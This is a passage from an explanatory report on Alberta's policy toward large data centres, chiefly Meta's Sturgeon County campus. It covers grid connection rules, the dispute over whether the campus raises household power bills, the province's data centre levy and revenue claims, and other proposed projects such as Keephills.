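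On 2 December 2026 the AESO announced plans to close this gap. Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids* (2026) reports that qualifying data centres on distribution lines would also have to match their demand with new generation and meet comparable technical standards. The local utility would have to file a separate request with the AESO for each data centre, which would make it harder for a series of small projects to go unnoticed.

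A data centre connected to local lines would also have to operate commercially for at least a year before asking for a transmission connection. This would presumably stop developers from starting quickly on a small local connection and then moving to the transmission system before showing that the business worked.

Ontario already applies its technical requirements to data centres of more than 10 MW on distribution lines, according to Slipp and colleagues. Alberta's requirement for matching generation would be a much heavier burden on a small project. A 900 MW gas plant can spread its costs over a large output, but a 20 MW data centre would need either its own small, less efficient plant or a share in someone else's.

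The AESO intends to submit the rules to the AUC in January 2027 and ask for an expedited review. It has not decided how they will apply to projects already seeking connections, so developers who chose local lines to avoid the BYOG requirement do not yet know whether it will apply to them.

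## The dispute over household power bills

When Meta announced its campus on 8 July 2026, the Government of Alberta said that transmission costs on Albertans' bills would fall by up to 6%. Two days later, MacPherson reported that the AESO expected its proposal for temporary grid power for data centres, called bridging, to "increase pool prices while reducing transmission costs". Both statements can be right because transmission and energy are billed as separate charges.

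Premier Danielle Smith went further on her radio show that Saturday, telling callers that the campus would not raise their utility bills, according to CP24's *Alberta premier offers reassurances on massive Meta data centre during radio show* (2026). Her claim is much harder to reconcile with the AESO's view. The AESO's July statement concerned bridged data centres, which do not include Meta's, but in August it said that new load in general should raise pool prices until new supply arrives, according to CTV News' *Meta data centre could drive up Albertans’ power bills*.

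### Where the 6% comes from

Meta will pay part of the fixed cost of Alberta's existing power lines, so other customers will pay less of it. Meta's transmission fees will be nearly C$200 million a year, according to the Government of Alberta's *Will my power bill go up?*, and the province derives its 6% figure from those fees.

The province says the 6% applies only to the transmission charge. An average household paid about C$25 a month for transmission in 2025, so it could save at most C$1.50 a month, or C$18 a year, which is about 1% of its whole bill. The Pembina Institute's *Data centres, rising demand, and Alberta's energy bills* also gives the C$1.50 figure.

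Meta lowers other customers' charges by using the grid and paying for it, so the saving will probably shrink once Greenlight supplies much of the campus's power. The province got this backwards in its July news release, where it credited the saving to Meta's power plant on the grounds that the plant would reduce the campus's draw on the grid.

*Footing the Bill* (Noel and Pickup, 2026), an analysis for the Pembina Institute, estimates that households would save up to C$29 a year on transmission before Greenlight opens, more than the province promises. But the average saving it estimates for 2027 to 2031 is only about C$13 a year, or C$65 in total. Two years at C$29 would account for C$58 of that, leaving about C$7 for the period after the plant starts.

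### How Meta can raise the price of energy

Alberta's electricity demand averaged 10,046 MW in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Wholesale Market Report* (2026) from the Market Surveillance Administrator (MSA), the province's electricity market monitor. A campus drawing 970 MW around the clock would add nearly 10% to that average and push the AESO towards more expensive offers from generators.

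Chris Connoly, who manages large connections for the AESO, said at a consultation session in June that bridging would make existing plants run more, "and that will drive prices upwards". He expected the higher prices to attract new plants and then fall again.

The province promises that "not one dollar" of Meta's plant, connection or fees will go on a household's bill. Even if it keeps that promise, the project could still raise the wholesale pool price and make electricity more expensive for everyone else.

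### A worked example

Consider a home that uses 600 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, pays C$25 for transmission and receives the full 6% reduction. It breaks even when the extra cost of energy equals the C$1.50 it saves:

break-even rise = C$1.50 ÷ 600 kWh = 0.25 cents per kWh

This equals C$2.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the unit used for the pool price. The table shows how other price increases would change the bill, assuming the retailer passes on the full amount. The numbers are illustrative and leave out tax.

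| Rise in energy price (cents per kWh) | Extra energy cost per month | Transmission saving per month | Net change per month | Net change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C$0.60 | C$1.50 | −C$0.90 | −C$11 |
| 0.25 | C$1.50 | C$1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | C$2.40 | C$1.50 | +C$0.90 | +C$11 |
| 1.7 | C$10.20 | C$1.50 | +C$8.70 | +C$104 |
| 3.4 | C$20.40 | C$1.50 | +C$18.90 | +C$227 |

A larger home would have about the same break-even point if its utility charges for transmission by the kilowatt-hour, because the saving and the extra cost would both grow with electricity use. The break-even rise is also small for this market, at about 8% of the average pool price in the second quarter of 2026, which was unusually low at C$29.47 per MWh.

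### The gap between 2028 and 2030

Meta expects to start drawing power in the second half of 2028, and Greenlight is due to start up in the second half of 2030. For about two years, the campus can draw up to 970 MW from the grid with no new plant to offset it, though it may draw much less at first, depending on how quickly Meta installs its chips. Capital Power's contract to supply 250 MW adds no new generation, because that power will come from plants that already serve other Albertans.

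Smith answered that surplus energy on the grid would serve Meta until the gas plant opened. Alberta does have a surplus in most hours. In the second quarter of 2026, owners of gas-fired plants kept some capacity mothballed or shut down for commercial reasons. Its monthly averages ranged from 1,057 to 1,449 MW, slightly more than Meta may draw. The price of power was zero 23% of the time, a quarterly record, and Meta could have run in many of those hours without raising the price much.

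The surplus is much less reliable in the hours that most affect cost. The most expensive tenth of hours accounted for 61% of the quarter's average price. On the evening of 25 May, the AESO declared a supply emergency for almost two and a half hours as wind and solar output fell. Three gas-fired units with a combined capacity of 950 MW were shut down at the time, and such units take 12 to 24 hours to start. On 7 and 28 May, the AESO probably avoided similar emergencies only because it had ordered an idle unit to run. Another 970 MW of demand would have made all three evenings harder to manage, unless owners had already responded to higher prices by keeping more units running.

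The surplus might shrink even without Meta. The Alberta MSA calculated that typical gas, wind and solar plants would all have lost money in the quarter, and the province says some owners have considered taking underused plants offline. That would also raise prices, so some of the increase after 2028 may have nothing to do with data centres.

Bridging could add to the pressure in the same years. If data centres used the whole 1,600 MW pool while Meta was waiting for Greenlight, new large loads would total 2,800 MW, more than a quarter of Alberta's current average demand. The AESO could interrupt the bridged loads during a shortage, but they would still raise prices in ordinary hours.

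The AESO set its limits to protect reliability, not to control prices. The province said in its July news release that the analysis behind the 1,200 MW limit ensured that new connections would not "negatively affect ratepayers", but that calculation did not include prices. The retailer Direct Energy wrote that AESO staff had indicated they did not consider affordability when setting the 1,600 MW bridging limit.

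### The forecast that prices will triple

On 20 July, Canada's National Observer reported that Alberta's power industry expected data centres to triple electricity prices. Pixel Envy's *Blaming Data Centres, Alberta Electricity Industry Expects Tripling of Power Prices*, a blog post quoting the article, gives the underlying forecasts. Capital Power's Avik Dey told analysts he could not rule out C$80 or C$90 per MWh by early 2028, and TransAlta predicted an average of C$100 by 2029.

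Only TransAlta forecasts a tripling, and from a very low baseline. The pool price averaged about C$31 in the first half of 2026, and June's average of C$17.36 was the lowest inflation-adjusted monthly average on record. Noel and Pickup give annual averages of C$162 for 2022 and C$63 for 2024. A price of C$100 would be about 60% higher than in 2024 but well below the 2022 peak. Neither forecast is impartial, because both companies own power plants that would earn more at these prices and Dey was speaking to investors' analysts.

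If the pool price tripled, household bills would rise by a much smaller proportion. Energy makes up about 40% of the average household's annual bill of C$1,700. At 600 kWh a month, that is about 9.4 cents per kWh, roughly three times the pool price in early 2026. Retailers had bought much of that power in advance or were charging for the risk that prices would rise. A pool price of C$100 per MWh is 10 cents per kWh, slightly more than households were paying for energy, so retail prices would still have to go up.

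Forward prices are a less biased forecast, because traders who agree today on a price for power delivered in a later year lose money if they guess badly. TC Energy, a pipeline and power company, publishes indicative forward prices for its customers. The table shows its prices for a constant supply of power through each year, in dollars per MWh.

| Date of price | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
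| 1 November 2025 | 61.00 | 80.00 | not listed |
| 4 May 2026 | 45.76 | 58.51 | 63.76 |
| 14 July 2026 | 46.61 | 65.38 | 80.88 |
| 4 August 2026 | 45.02 | 64.29 | 80.39 |

The forward power price for 2029, the first full year in which Meta could be on the grid without Greenlight, was C$63.76 in May, according to TC Energy's *Power Market Update* (2026). It had risen by about C$17 by the time TC Energy published its July prices, six days after Meta's announcement. The forward price of gas for 2029 fell slightly over the same period, so fuel costs do not explain the rise. The MSA attributed the second quarter's increases in the 2029 and 2030 power prices largely to data centre developments.

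Meta's announcement accounts for only part of the C$17. It raised the 2029 price by 5%, or nearly C$4, to C$80.55. That increase is more than the C$2.50 needed to cancel the transmission saving. The increase probably understates Meta's full effect, because traders already expected a data centre at Greenlight. The 2030 price moved only 1% on the news, which the MSA took to mean that traders had already factored the campus into that year's price.

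Other events also moved the 2029 price. It rose by C$4.25 on 15 May, when Ottawa and Alberta announced how they would carry out their accord on carbon prices and electricity rules, and by another C$3.25 in late May, when supply was tight. The accord made gas plants more expensive to run from 2030 but also made data centres more likely, so the 15 May increase is hard to attribute to one cause.

The price response to an earlier announcement gives another rough measure. In June 2025, when the AESO announced that it would connect 1,200 MW of new large load, the 2028 price rose from C$70 to C$78 in three days. TC Energy was quoting C$80 for 2028 by that November, but only C$64.29 in August 2026, a month after the Meta deal. Low pool prices and cheaper gas had more than offset the effect of a confirmed data centre, although Meta would be running for at most half of 2028.

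Forward prices can be wrong too. Few companies trade Alberta power years ahead, and the 2030 contract first traded on 26 June 2026. Pool prices in the second quarter of 2026 were lower than traders had expected.

### The Pembina Institute's estimate

Noel and Pickup produced the most widely reported estimate of how much Meta's data centre would add to household power bills. They compared bills with and without the campus and concluded that the average household would pay C$267 to C$462 more per year from 2027 to 2031, an increase of 15% to 25%. Energy costs would rise by C$282 to C$477, while transmission costs would fall by C$13. The high estimate assumes that the campus runs more often when demand peaks than the low estimate does.

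These figures look high compared with forward prices. For a home using 600 kWh a month, they imply that Meta raises the energy price by an average of 3.9 to 6.6 cents per kWh over five years, including about 18 months before the campus opens. TC Energy's July forward prices rise by C$34 per MWh, or 3.4 cents per kWh, between 2027 and 2029. The increase is larger in daytime and evening hours, when households use more of their power, so the Institute's low figure is conceivable if Meta causes nearly all of the increase. But traders also had to consider other data centres, carbon costs and the 2028 market redesign. The high figure would require a much larger price increase than traders expected.

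If Meta's effect in 2029 is between the C$4 rise on its announcement and the full C$17 rise from May to July, the net cost in the worked example is about C$11 to C$104 a year. The range is rough, but the likely cost is well below the Institute's estimate, and bills would still rise, contrary to Smith's promise.

The utilities ministry accused the Institute of fearmongering. It said the analysis ignored the new generation that higher demand would attract and the rules that shield customers from wholesale prices. New generation is a good reason to expect lower prices eventually, but it does less to answer David Pickup's main point, that the increase comes from the data centre starting up before its plant. A company that ordered another gas plant in response to Meta's announcement probably wouldn't have it running before Greenlight.

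Two large retailers share some of the Institute's concerns. EPCOR, an Edmonton utility, told the AESO that letting large users start without their own power would "almost certainly increase electricity prices", and that other customers would in effect pay for bridging. Direct Energy also warned of higher prices. Both companies, or their affiliates, supply households at regulated default rates, so they could lose money if wholesale costs rose faster than the rates they are allowed to charge.

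Evidence from the United States also suggests that data centres raise power prices. In Perspectives Journal's *Alberta’s Electricity Deregulation and Data Centre Gamble* (2026), economist Edgardo Sepulveda cites new research that found the largest increases at privately owned utilities in deregulated regions, the closest American equivalent to Alberta's system. Those increases are a poor guide to the size of the effect in Alberta, because some of those regions also pay generators to keep plants available and Alberta does not.

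Opposition leader Naheed Nenshi accepts that the 6% transmission saving is "probably true" but expects higher gas prices to outweigh it. The province wants data centres to support the price of gas, and gas-fired plants set the price of power 78% of the time in the second quarter of 2026. A typical efficient plant burns about 7.5 gigajoules per MWh, so an increase of 33 cents per gigajoule would cancel the saving. Households that heat with gas would also pay more for heating. However, Greenlight's first phase will use less than 1% of western Canada's gas, so Meta is unlikely to cause such an increase by itself.

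After 2030, the effect on household bills depends on whether new plants keep pace with new data centres. Kari Hyde of the Pembina Institute called bring your own generation "a useful starting point, but it's not an affordability strategy" in Daily Hive's *Will Alberta's push for AI data centres affect my power bill?* (2026). The policy requires a data centre to match its demand in megawatts, but does not require the new plant to offer its power cheaply.

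### Smith's advice to lock in a price

In late August 2026, Smith advised worried Albertans to "lock in a price" for electricity before Meta connected to the grid, while insisting that the campus would not raise prices (MacPherson, 2026, *Smith Tells Albertans to ‘Lock In’ Power Prices*). At a virtual town hall that month, she said companies coming to Alberta needed a plan to build their own power. A fixed price is sensible protection against swings from any cause, but customers have little reason to lock one in before Meta arrives unless prices might be higher afterwards.

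The advice is good for households on the default rate, whatever Meta does. That rate is about 12 cents per kWh until the end of 2026, according to the Utilities Consumer Advocate's *Regulated rates*. EPCOR's *Historical electricity rates* lists one retail brand's two-year fixed price of 8.63 cents in October 2025. At that price, a home using 600 kWh a month would save about C$20 a month. About one in five eligible customers were still on the default rate at the end of 2025, according to the Alberta MSA's *Rate of Last Resort Report* (2026). Some may be unable to switch because they cannot pass a retailer's credit check or pay a deposit.

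A fixed-rate contract protects a household from Meta's effect on power prices only if it lasts long enough. A two-year contract signed in August 2026 would expire in August 2028, when the campus might be starting up. A three-year contract would expire after that but before Greenlight opened, while a five-year contract would last until after the opening if Greenlight was on time. But a retailer offering five years has to buy power for 2029 and 2030 in advance or risk buying it later, so it will include the expected price increase in the rate it charges. When the ministry cited fixed rates as protection, Pickup replied that "even those fixed prices over time are going to shift as well."

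Customers who stay on the default rate have some protection too. The rate is fixed for two years at a time and can change by no more than 10% between terms. The MSA forecasts a rate of 12.82 cents per kWh for 2027 and 2028 in the Calgary utility ENMAX's area. The cap would then allow at most 14.1 cents in 2029 and 2030, or another C$7.70 a month for a home using 600 kWh. Customers pay for part of this protection, because some providers already charge extra in case the cap later prevents them from recovering their costs. Regulators can reopen a rate during a term if a provider's financial results fall outside set limits.

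### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence before 2028 would be an hourly simulation of Alberta's market with and without Meta, published with its assumptions. The AESO and the MSA do not appear to have released one. It would need to include the plants that owners might close if Meta did not come, those they might reopen or build if it did, and Meta's expected demand, especially on winter evenings when supply is tight. Noel and Pickup estimate that the difference between a data centre running less and running more at peak times is C$195 a year for each household, over ten times the province's promised saving on transmission.

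The transmission claim is easier to check. The province could publish what it expects Meta to pay each year, including after Greenlight starts supplying the campus. If the C$200 million falls sharply in 2031, the saving will fall too.

Once the campus is running, the MSA could take the offers generators made in each hour, remove Meta's demand and recalculate the price. It already does something similar to estimate what plants would earn under the coming market redesign. The result would somewhat overstate Meta's effect if owners had already closed or idled plants they would have kept open without it, and understate it if the opposite were true. Comparing prices before and after Meta connects would be much less reliable, because the annual average fell by C$99 between 2022 and 2024 for reasons unrelated to Meta, and the new market rules are due to take effect in the same year the campus is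 expected to open.

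## What Alberta offers data centres and what it collects

The province argues that Albertans come out ahead on Meta's campus because the project gets no public support. The Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta selling out to big tech?* gives the terms as "No subsidies. No discounted power. No tax holidays. No taxpayer backstop." The province expects about C$250 million a year from the project. The claim of no public support is close to true for Alberta's own government, although a federal agency has reportedly lent money to the power plant. The revenue claim is weaker, because most of the C$250 million will probably never reach the provincial treasury.

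### What the province offers

Alberta's main offer to data centres is faster approvals. Under the Expedited 120-Day Approvals Act, 2026, the province can designate projects worth at least C$250 million, and regulators then have 120 days to decide each permit, according to the Government of Alberta. Greenlight's developers applied to the AUC in August 2025 and got approval about ten months later, so a 120-day limit on the whole review would have saved them around six months. The concierge team from the 2024 strategy also guides companies through the approvals but cannot waive any of them.

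Alberta's taxes are low too. The province taxes corporate profits at 8%, for a combined federal and provincial rate of 23%, according to EY's *Alberta Budget 2026 discussed* (2026). It has no provincial sales tax. Municipalities tax a data centre's land, buildings and cooling systems but not its computing equipment, which makes up most of the centre's value, according to Alberta Municipalities' *What property tax is generated from a data centre?*

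The province contrasts itself with places that give data centre developers tax exemptions worth billions of dollars, and says it "refused to compete that way". But many of the American exemptions are from sales tax on computing equipment, and Alberta has no provincial sales tax to waive. A state that waived a 6% sales tax on C$10 billion of servers would give up C$600 million in revenue. Alberta would give up nothing on the same purchase, though the company would pay no state or provincial sales tax in either place.

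Municipalities may grant property tax incentives or deferrals for up to 15 years, according to Town and Country Today's *Alberta introduces new levy framework for AI data centres*. The July announcement mentions no such relief for Meta. Sturgeon County's mayor expects the project to bring in more than C$40 million a year in property tax, so any relief would have to be partial.

Alberta's government can easily keep its promise not to discount power, since it owns no utility and has no cheap electricity to hand out. Meta pays a contract price for its power and standard rates for transmission. But it did benefit from a scarce grid connection. The AESO allocated its 1,200 MW of grid capacity for free, apart from refundable security, and developers then traded their shares of that capacity, which shows it had value. An auction could have captured some of that value for other customers. Instead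 it went to the developers, and the C$190 million Pembina received for its land may include part of it.

### Federal support, and what counts as a subsidy

Export Development Canada, the federal export credit agency, lent Greenlight between C$100 million and C$200 million, according to an investigation by Canada's National Observer that MacPherson cites. The plant's owners are borrowing about 60% of its C$4.6 billion cost, so the loan would be roughly 4% to 7% of the debt. The interest rate is not public. If it were one percentage point below a commercial lender's rate, a C$200 million loan would save the owners C$2 million a year, which is trivial next to the roughly C$650 million a year the plant is expected to receive in capacity payments.

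The federal loan affects what the province can say about public funding. The Government of Alberta states in its current guidance that "Alberta provides no subsidy", which remains true because the lender is federal. *Is Alberta selling out to big tech?* claims that "Not a dollar of public money goes to these projects", which is no longer true if the report of the loan is right. The owners have to repay the money, but until they do, federal taxpayers carry some of the risk.

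Federal tax rules also help data centres by delaying their income tax. Canadian businesses in any industry can generally deduct 55% of the remaining value of their computer equipment each year, which adds up to about 80% of the cost after two full years of deductions. Ottawa has at times allowed even faster write-offs.

More federal help may follow. Ignasiak and colleagues note that Ottawa and Alberta committed in their November 2025 memorandum to a policy framework by July 2026 that would include incentives for large data centres. The suspension of federal clean electricity rules under the same memorandum is probably worth much more to Greenlight than a loan of this size.

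Whether any of this is a subsidy depends on the definition. The World Trade Organization's definition, which is widely used and fairly strict, requires a financial contribution from a government or public body that leaves the recipient better off than it would be on market terms. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, a service or a tax the government chooses not to collect. Trade rules restrict a subsidy only if it is also specific to certain companies or industries.

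| Measure | Is it a subsidy specific to data centres? |
|---|---|
| Permit decisions within 120 days | No. The government makes no financial contribution |
| Concierge team | Yes, but a tiny one: a free service for one industry |
| 8% corporate tax and no sales tax | No. Every industry gets the same terms |
| No property tax on computing equipment | Probably not, though data centres gain the most from it |
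| Municipal property tax relief | Yes, if a municipality grants it. The Meta announcement mentions none |
| The 970 MW grid allocation | Arguable. It was free and valuable, but Meta pays standard rates to use it |
| Export Development Canada's loan | Yes, if the terms are better than a commercial lender's |
| Write-offs for computer equipment | No. They are open to any business |
| Suspension of clean electricity rules | No, although it may be the most valuable item here |

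The province's claim is therefore largely accurate about its own cash, but it could become less so if Alberta starts paying for infrastructure. In September 2026, The Narwhal described a leaked cabinet report with possible plans to overhaul the province's gas pipelines to spur AI data centre construction. The passage quoted in *About Those Property Taxes* (Heer, 2026) doesn't specify who would pay. If taxpayers did, on terms a private pipeline company would refuse, they would be subsidizing both gas producers and data centres.

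### How the levy works

Alberta created its data centre levy because its ordinary taxes raise little from the industry. The Government of Alberta's *Levy Administration Technical Discussion* (2025), a consultation held that summer, cited research showing that data centres "pay little corporate taxes in Alberta under the current rules". Fast write-offs are one likely reason. Another is that Canada divides a company's taxable profit among the provinces largely by payroll and sales, and a data centre has few employees.

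The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) set up the levy. As introduced, the bill applies it to data centres with an electricity capacity of 75 MW or more. The bill counts all of a company's Alberta data centres together, along with those of its affiliates, so a company that spreads small sites across the province might avoid the AESO's generation rules but would still owe the levy. The bill exempts equipment that First Nations or their members own on reserve land.

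Whoever possesses the equipment pays the levy, so a small firm that rents space in a large shared data centre owes it on its own servers. The levy covers servers, racks, network switches and the cooling parts inside the racks, but not anything that municipalities can already tax.

The calculation is:

levy = rate × (45% of the cost of newer equipment + 15% of the cost of older equipment)

Equipment counts as newer for its first three year-ends. The 45% is a rough average of its value over those years, since elsewhere the bill values used equipment that a company buys at 75%, then 45%, then 15% of its cost when new.

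The rate depends on where the power comes from. The 2025 bill set it at 2% for ordinary grid power, 1% for grid power matched by new generating capacity, and 0% for power that never crossed the grid. A second law, Bill 17, changed the formula in spring 2026 (CBA Alberta, 2026). The Government of Alberta's *Implementing Budget 2026* (2026) says the rate now depends on how much grid power a data centre actually uses, with 0% for the rest of its power. It doesn't mention the 1% rate, so it is unclear whether a data centre that relies on a new plant elsewhere on the grid still gets the discount.

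Sources give different start dates because the levy starts in stages. The Rural Municipalities of Alberta's *Data Centre Levy Announcement* (2025) gives 31 December 2026, when the province will first value equipment. Companies then have 14 months to pay, so the first payments are due at the end of February 2028. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta budget includes data centre levy, cybersecurity spending* (2026) reports that the 2026 budget projects C$102 million from the levy. Signal49 Research's *Soft Oil Prices Take a Toll on the Books* (2026) reports that this revenue is expected to start in the 2028–29 fiscal year. If Meta opens its campus in the second half of 2028, its first payment will be due in February 2030.

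### An example with C$10 billion of equipment

Official descriptions of a levy of "up to 2 per cent on the value" of computing equipment suggest that C$10 billion of servers would bring in C$200 million in the first year. Under the bill's formula, the amount is less than half of that, because the 2% applies to 45% of the cost:

C$10 billion × 45% × 2% = C$90 million

After three years it drops to C$30 million. The table shows what happens when the data centre gets some of its power from an on-site plant, assuming the rate falls in proportion, as it did in the 2025 bill.

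| Share of power from the grid | Rate | Levy per year, first three years | Levy per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | C$90 million | C$30 million |
| Half | 1% | C$45 million | C$15 million |
| A quarter | 0.5% | C$22.5 million | C$7.5 million |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Over five years at the full rate, the company would pay C$330 million, or 3.3% of the equipment's cost. Replacing the equipment would restart the cycle.

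Meta will probably pay the full rate at first, because its campus will run entirely on grid power until Greenlight opens. Its rate could then fall sharply, to about 0.5% if Greenlight supplied three-quarters of the power directly and Capital Power's contract covered the rest through the grid. The levy rewards companies for bringing their own power, as the province intended, but revenue from Meta may therefore peak in the first two or three years.

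The tax credit reduces the province's gain further. A company subtracts the levy it has paid from its Alberta corporate income tax, dollar for dollar, and can carry any unused credit forward for seven years, so in practice the levy works as a minimum tax.

Suppose the company in the example earns C$500 million of taxable profit in Alberta. It would owe C$40 million in income tax at 8%, but the credit from its C$90 million levy cancels that. Alberta collects C$90 million in total, C$50 million more than it would have without the levy, and the company keeps C$50 million of credit for later years. If the profit were C$2 billion, the income tax would be C$160 million and the credit would cut it to C$70 million. Alberta would then collect C$160 million in total, the same as without the levy. The levy adds no revenue once taxable profit in Alberta passes about C$1.1 billion.

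The levy's burden therefore falls most heavily on companies with little or no profit. Mondaq's *Alberta confirms new AI data centre levy* calls the levy "a real cost" for them and neutral for profitable ones. That is awkward for a province that hopes its own start-ups will build data centres. Industry executives told The Logic (2025) that the "server tax" could hamper Alberta's efforts to attract investment. An annual charge that starts at 0.9% of the equipment's cost and later falls seems unlikely to decide where a company like Meta builds.

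The bill also lets the finance minister sign an agreement of up to 25 years with a company that changes the size and timing of its annual payments. The total can't be less than the company would have owed under the formula in force when it signed. But the bill doesn't adjust that total for interest, so a company would gain by postponing payments. At an interest rate of 5%, a C$90 million payment postponed by ten years costs the equivalent of C$55 million today. An agreement that postponed payments in this way would be a subsidy under the definition above. The July announcement doesn't mention any such agreement with Meta.

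### What the C$250 million contains

Premier Danielle Smith said the project would bring in about C$250 million a year "at a minimum" for "the Alberta economy, or the Alberta Treasury" (Kavanagh, 2026, *New data centre will inject $250M per year into Alberta economy*). Her wording leaves unclear how much of that would go to the government. The province has published no full breakdown, but in its list of figures it says the total covers royalties, taxes, levies and transmission fees, and it gives separate estimates for two large parts.

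| Part | Amount per year | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission fees | C$196.8 million | The owners of Alberta's power lines |
| Property tax | More than C$40 million, by the mayor's estimate | Mainly Sturgeon County |
| Everything else | About C$13 million, by subtraction | The province |

On this split, transmission fees are 79% of the total. They benefit Albertans through the promised saving of up to 6% on transmission charges, so adding that saving to the C$250 million counts the same money twice. The fees also can't pay for hospitals, although the Government of Alberta says that revenue on this scale "helps pay for healthcare, education and public safety".

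The remaining C$13 million seems too small, because gas royalties and education property tax could leave little of it for the levy. Greenlight would burn about C$109 million of gas a year at C$2 a gigajoule. Royalties of 5% to 10% of that value would be between C$5 million and C$11 million. The province also collects an education property tax, which EY puts at C$4.17 per C$1,000 of assessed non-residential property. On a campus assessed at C$5 billion, that would add C$21 million, unless the mayor's estimate already includes it.

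One possible explanation is that the province expects the levy to bring in very little once Greenlight is running. But the transmission estimate assumes the campus uses 90% of a 970 MW connection, as it would before Greenlight opens, when the levy would be highest. With C$10 billion of equipment installed, the transmission fees, property tax and levy would then total about C$327 million. If Meta installed the roughly C$70 billion of equipment that outside estimates suggest for a full gigawatt, the levy alone could reach C$630 million in a year.

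Smith's "minimum" may therefore be cautious for 2029, but it looks less safe for 2031 and later, when Greenlight should reduce both the levy and the campus's use of the grid. A year-by-year forecast would clear this up. At the full rate, the budget's C$102 million corresponds to about C$11 billion of new equipment across all the data centres that pay.

Even if the whole C$250 million went to the treasury, it would equal less than 3% of the C$9.4 billion deficit that EY reports for 2026–27. That is useful revenue from a single project, but Alberta would need many more such projects to change its finances. The C$250 million also doesn't account for any increase in what Albertans pay for power.

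### The "digital refinery" argument

The province bases its broader case on Peter Tertzakian's estimate that a gigajoule of gas worth C$2 becomes about C$2,100 of AI output, about 1,000 times its value. The province says refining oil into kerosene multiplied the value of the energy by about 4, making fertilizer from gas by about 9, and smelting aluminium by 15 to 20. Glubish describes data centres as a way of getting gas to market "through ones and zeros", without waiting for a pipeline.

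An estimate of C$2,100 of AI output per gigajoule looks high for Meta's campus. Greenlight's first phase would burn about 54 million gigajoules a year at full output, which would make its AI output worth C$114 billion a year. A gigawatt campus typically costs about C$85 billion, including chips, so it would earn back its cost in about nine months. Very few investments do that, and if this one did, competition would probably push down the price of AI output. Meta also makes most of its money from advertising and gives much of its AI away, so it may not sell the output at anything near that price.

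The table estimates where the C$2,100 would go, assuming that figure is correct. It spreads the cost of building the campus over 20 years and the cost of the chips over five.

| Payment | Per gigajoule of gas | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | C$2 | Producers, and the province through royalties |
| The province's C$250 million a year | C$5 | Line owners, the county and the province |
| Greenlight's capacity payments | C$12 | The plant's owners and lenders |
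| Building the campus | C$12 | Contractors, workers and equipment suppliers |
| Chips and other computing equipment | About C$260 | Mostly foreign manufacturers |
| Everything else | About C$1,800 | Meta, for its other costs and profit |

The first four rows add up to C$31, or 1.5% of the total, and not all of that stays in Alberta. For example, Morgan Stanley's fund owns almost half of the plant, and the plant's turbines come from Siemens Energy. If AI output were worth only a tenth as much as the province says, the C$31 would not change, though it would be about 15% of that output's value. Alberta's earnings depend on how much gas, power and construction Meta buys and on the taxes and fees it pays, and hardly at all on the value of the AI.

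The multiple is large because gas is a tiny part of the cost of AI. Fertilizer makers care a great deal about the price of gas because it is their main ingredient. A company that spends C$2 on gas for every C$260 on chips has much less reason to move for cheap gas, and more reason to go where it can get power soonest. The argument also weakens the case for the province's tax policy, because if each gigajoule really did produce C$2,100 of output, Alberta could tax the project far more than it does and the project would still be profitable, provided no other place offered a better deal.

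The province calls it "a fair trade" that Meta keeps the value of the intelligence. It says the full value will stay at home when Alberta and Canadian companies build their own data centres. Those companies would keep the profit, but they would still have to buy the chips abroad and would need a customer base on the scale of Meta's.

The 2025 consultation on the levy also asked about an "in-kind compute program", in which data centres would contribute computing capacity. This would have been a more direct way to keep some of the computing in Alberta, but the levy provisions in the bill that followed require payment only in money.

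## Other large data centre projects in Alberta

In early December 2026, five months after its announcement, Meta appeared to be the only technology company committed to a large data centre in Alberta. Several developers had proposed campuses at least as big as Meta's, and the owners of Alberta's power plants reported plenty of interest, but the province needs more than one tenant to become a hub.

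A proposed data centre is much more likely to be built if it has a named company to use its computers, a secure power supply and committed funding from investors. The table shows how Meta's campus and six other projects compare on these criteria.

| Project and sponsor | Planned size | Named customer | Secured power | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon County (Meta) | 1 GW | Meta itself | 970 MW from the grid, plus a gas plant due in 2030 | More than C$13 billion |
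| Keephills (TransAlta, Brookfield and CPP Investments) | 230 MW, later up to 1,600 MW | None | 230 MW from the grid | No decision to build |
| Genesee (Capital Power) | Up to 2 GW | None | No grid contract | No decision to build |
| Lynx (linked to Pembina) | Up to 3.6 GW | None | Proposed gas plant | Land only |
| Wonder Valley (O'Leary Digital) | 7.5 GW | None | Proposed off-grid plants | No construction financing announced |
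| Olds (Synapse) | 1 GW | None | The AUC rejected its gas plant | No construction financing announced |
| Four smaller sites (Data District) | 240 MW in total | None | A power partner, but no published supply contract | C$1.26 billion budget, source of funds unclear |

Meta passes the first test easily because it is building for itself. Most of the other developers have not yet found the tenant they intend to build for, which makes the other two tests harder to pass. *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought* (Heer, 2026) quotes a feature by Josh Dzieza of The Verge in which Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem". A developer needs a large tenant to finance construction, but the tenant wants to see land, power and permits first.

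Palandjian said hyperscalers now want a plausible way to open their first buildings by mid-2028. Meta's grid contract lets its campus open around then. A developer who has to wait for a new gas plant can't offer a date close to that. Keephills is the only other project with a grid contract from the 2025 allocation, so it has the best chance of coming next.

### Keephills

TransAlta, a Calgary power company, wants to host a data centre on the land directly south of its gas-fired Keephills plant, west of Edmonton. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Brookfield, a global investment manager, and CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money. They now call the project the Boreal Technology Hub. In February TransAlta put its eventual size at up to 1 GW. By November the figure was 1.6 GW, according to CityNews' *Alberta data centre* (2026).

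The memorandum provides for a long-term agreement under which TransAlta would sell about 230 MW of power to the first phase. Brookfield and CPP Investments would still need a customer for the computing. They can afford to build without one but have not said they will. TransAlta's page for local residents states that the memorandum "does not mean a new data centre is being built at this time".

The partners have little money at risk so far. At the rate the AESO set in 2025, the security for 230 MW would be about C$32 million. That is roughly 1% of the cost of a 230 MW data centre, which would be about C$3 billion before chips at Meta's cost per megawatt.

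Parkland County rezoned the land in September 2025 to allow a data centre, but the partners also need a development permit. Baxtel's *TransAlta*, a trade directory entry, lists the permit application as still to come and the planned opening as 2028. On Energy estimates that a data centre takes at least 18 months to build, so construction would have to start by mid-2027 for a 2028 opening.

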